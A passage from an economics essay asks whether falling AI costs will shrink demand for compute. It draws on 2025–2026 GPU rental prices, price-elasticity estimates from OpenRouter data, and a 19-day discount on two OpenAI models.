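| 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.1 | × 1.3 | × 4 |
| 1.5 | × 3.2 | × 1,000 |

Demand for compute falls by the full factor of a million only if people wouldn't use more AI at any lower price. Otherwise, the last column is only an illustration, because elasticity is unlikely to stay constant while the price falls a millionfold. If sellers keep part of the saving as profit, use grows less and demand for compute is lower than the table shows.

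In January 2025 the low cost of DeepSeek's models alarmed investors in chip companies, much as Trask's argument would predict, but chip rents didn't collapse. Within days, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) described H100 prices as "soaring". Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* describes a weaker market in 2025, with rents reaching their low point after the shock and rising strongly only from December.

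GPU rents kept rising in 2026. By October they were up 160% since January for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, although chips normally lose value with age. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI, but Nebius's price list also shows increases, of 17% to 21% for four types of Nvidia chip.

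Trask took Alibaba's sharing of GPUs in China as a warning about demand. Within about six months of his post, H100 rents there had risen by 20–30%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026). US export controls limit the supply of Nvidia chips in China, so the increase doesn't come from demand alone.

Spending also rose. OpenAI's cloud bill more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, and Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 alone costs nearly as much per year as OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2025.

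So demand for compute grew quickly while AI became several times more efficient each year. This counts against the forecast of a collapse, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became much more capable, and AI agents created new uses for them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025. Customers had moved to better models instead of keeping the saving. The formula can't capture this because it assumes people keep buying the same product.

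Demirer and colleagues also estimated how use responds to price, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many companies. They compared companies selling the same open model on the same day, so differences in model quality could not explain the results. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more tokens. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.7% to 1.5%, so after a tenfold gain in efficiency, demand for compute could halve or more than triple.

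Even 1.1 is probably too high for the whole market. When one of 20 companies selling the same model cuts its price, it can take customers from the other 19 without anyone using more AI. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run, but they don't rule one out in the long run because companies need time to find uses for AI.

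Other work with OpenRouter's data found similar results. The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, estimated an elasticity of almost exactly one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that overall demand responds little to price, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose.

A large discount in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened when two OpenAI models became much cheaper for 19 days:

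| Model | Discount for most of the period | Daily tokens | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | × 13.8 | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | × 5.6 | 1.9 |

These figures are weaker evidence of a Jevons effect than they look, because price clearly wasn't the only thing driving demand. About three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors and the rest from other OpenAI models. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. Their prices doubled when the discount ended, but daily use afterwards was 38% higher than during the discount.

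All these estimates concern tokens that customers buy, not the compute that laboratories use for research and training, which is half or more of the total at OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory that learns to train ten times more efficiently can train a better model with the same chips, and it probably will if it is racing competitors.

Trask's forecast is more plausible over months than over years, because software can spread faster than people find new uses for it. If compute productivity suddenly rose tenfold, and the elasticity were 0.3 in the first few months but 1.2 after a few years, demand for compute would first fall to about 20% of its old level and later rise to about 160%. Companies that had borrowed to buy chips might fail before demand recovered. Nebius, for example, borrowed about $775 million in July 2026 against its GPUs and customer contracts.

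Unmet demand would make such a fall smaller. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in September 2026 a customer offered up to 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server, above the record rent of 87,000, and still couldn't find any. While customers like this are waiting, they will take some of the chips that better software frees.
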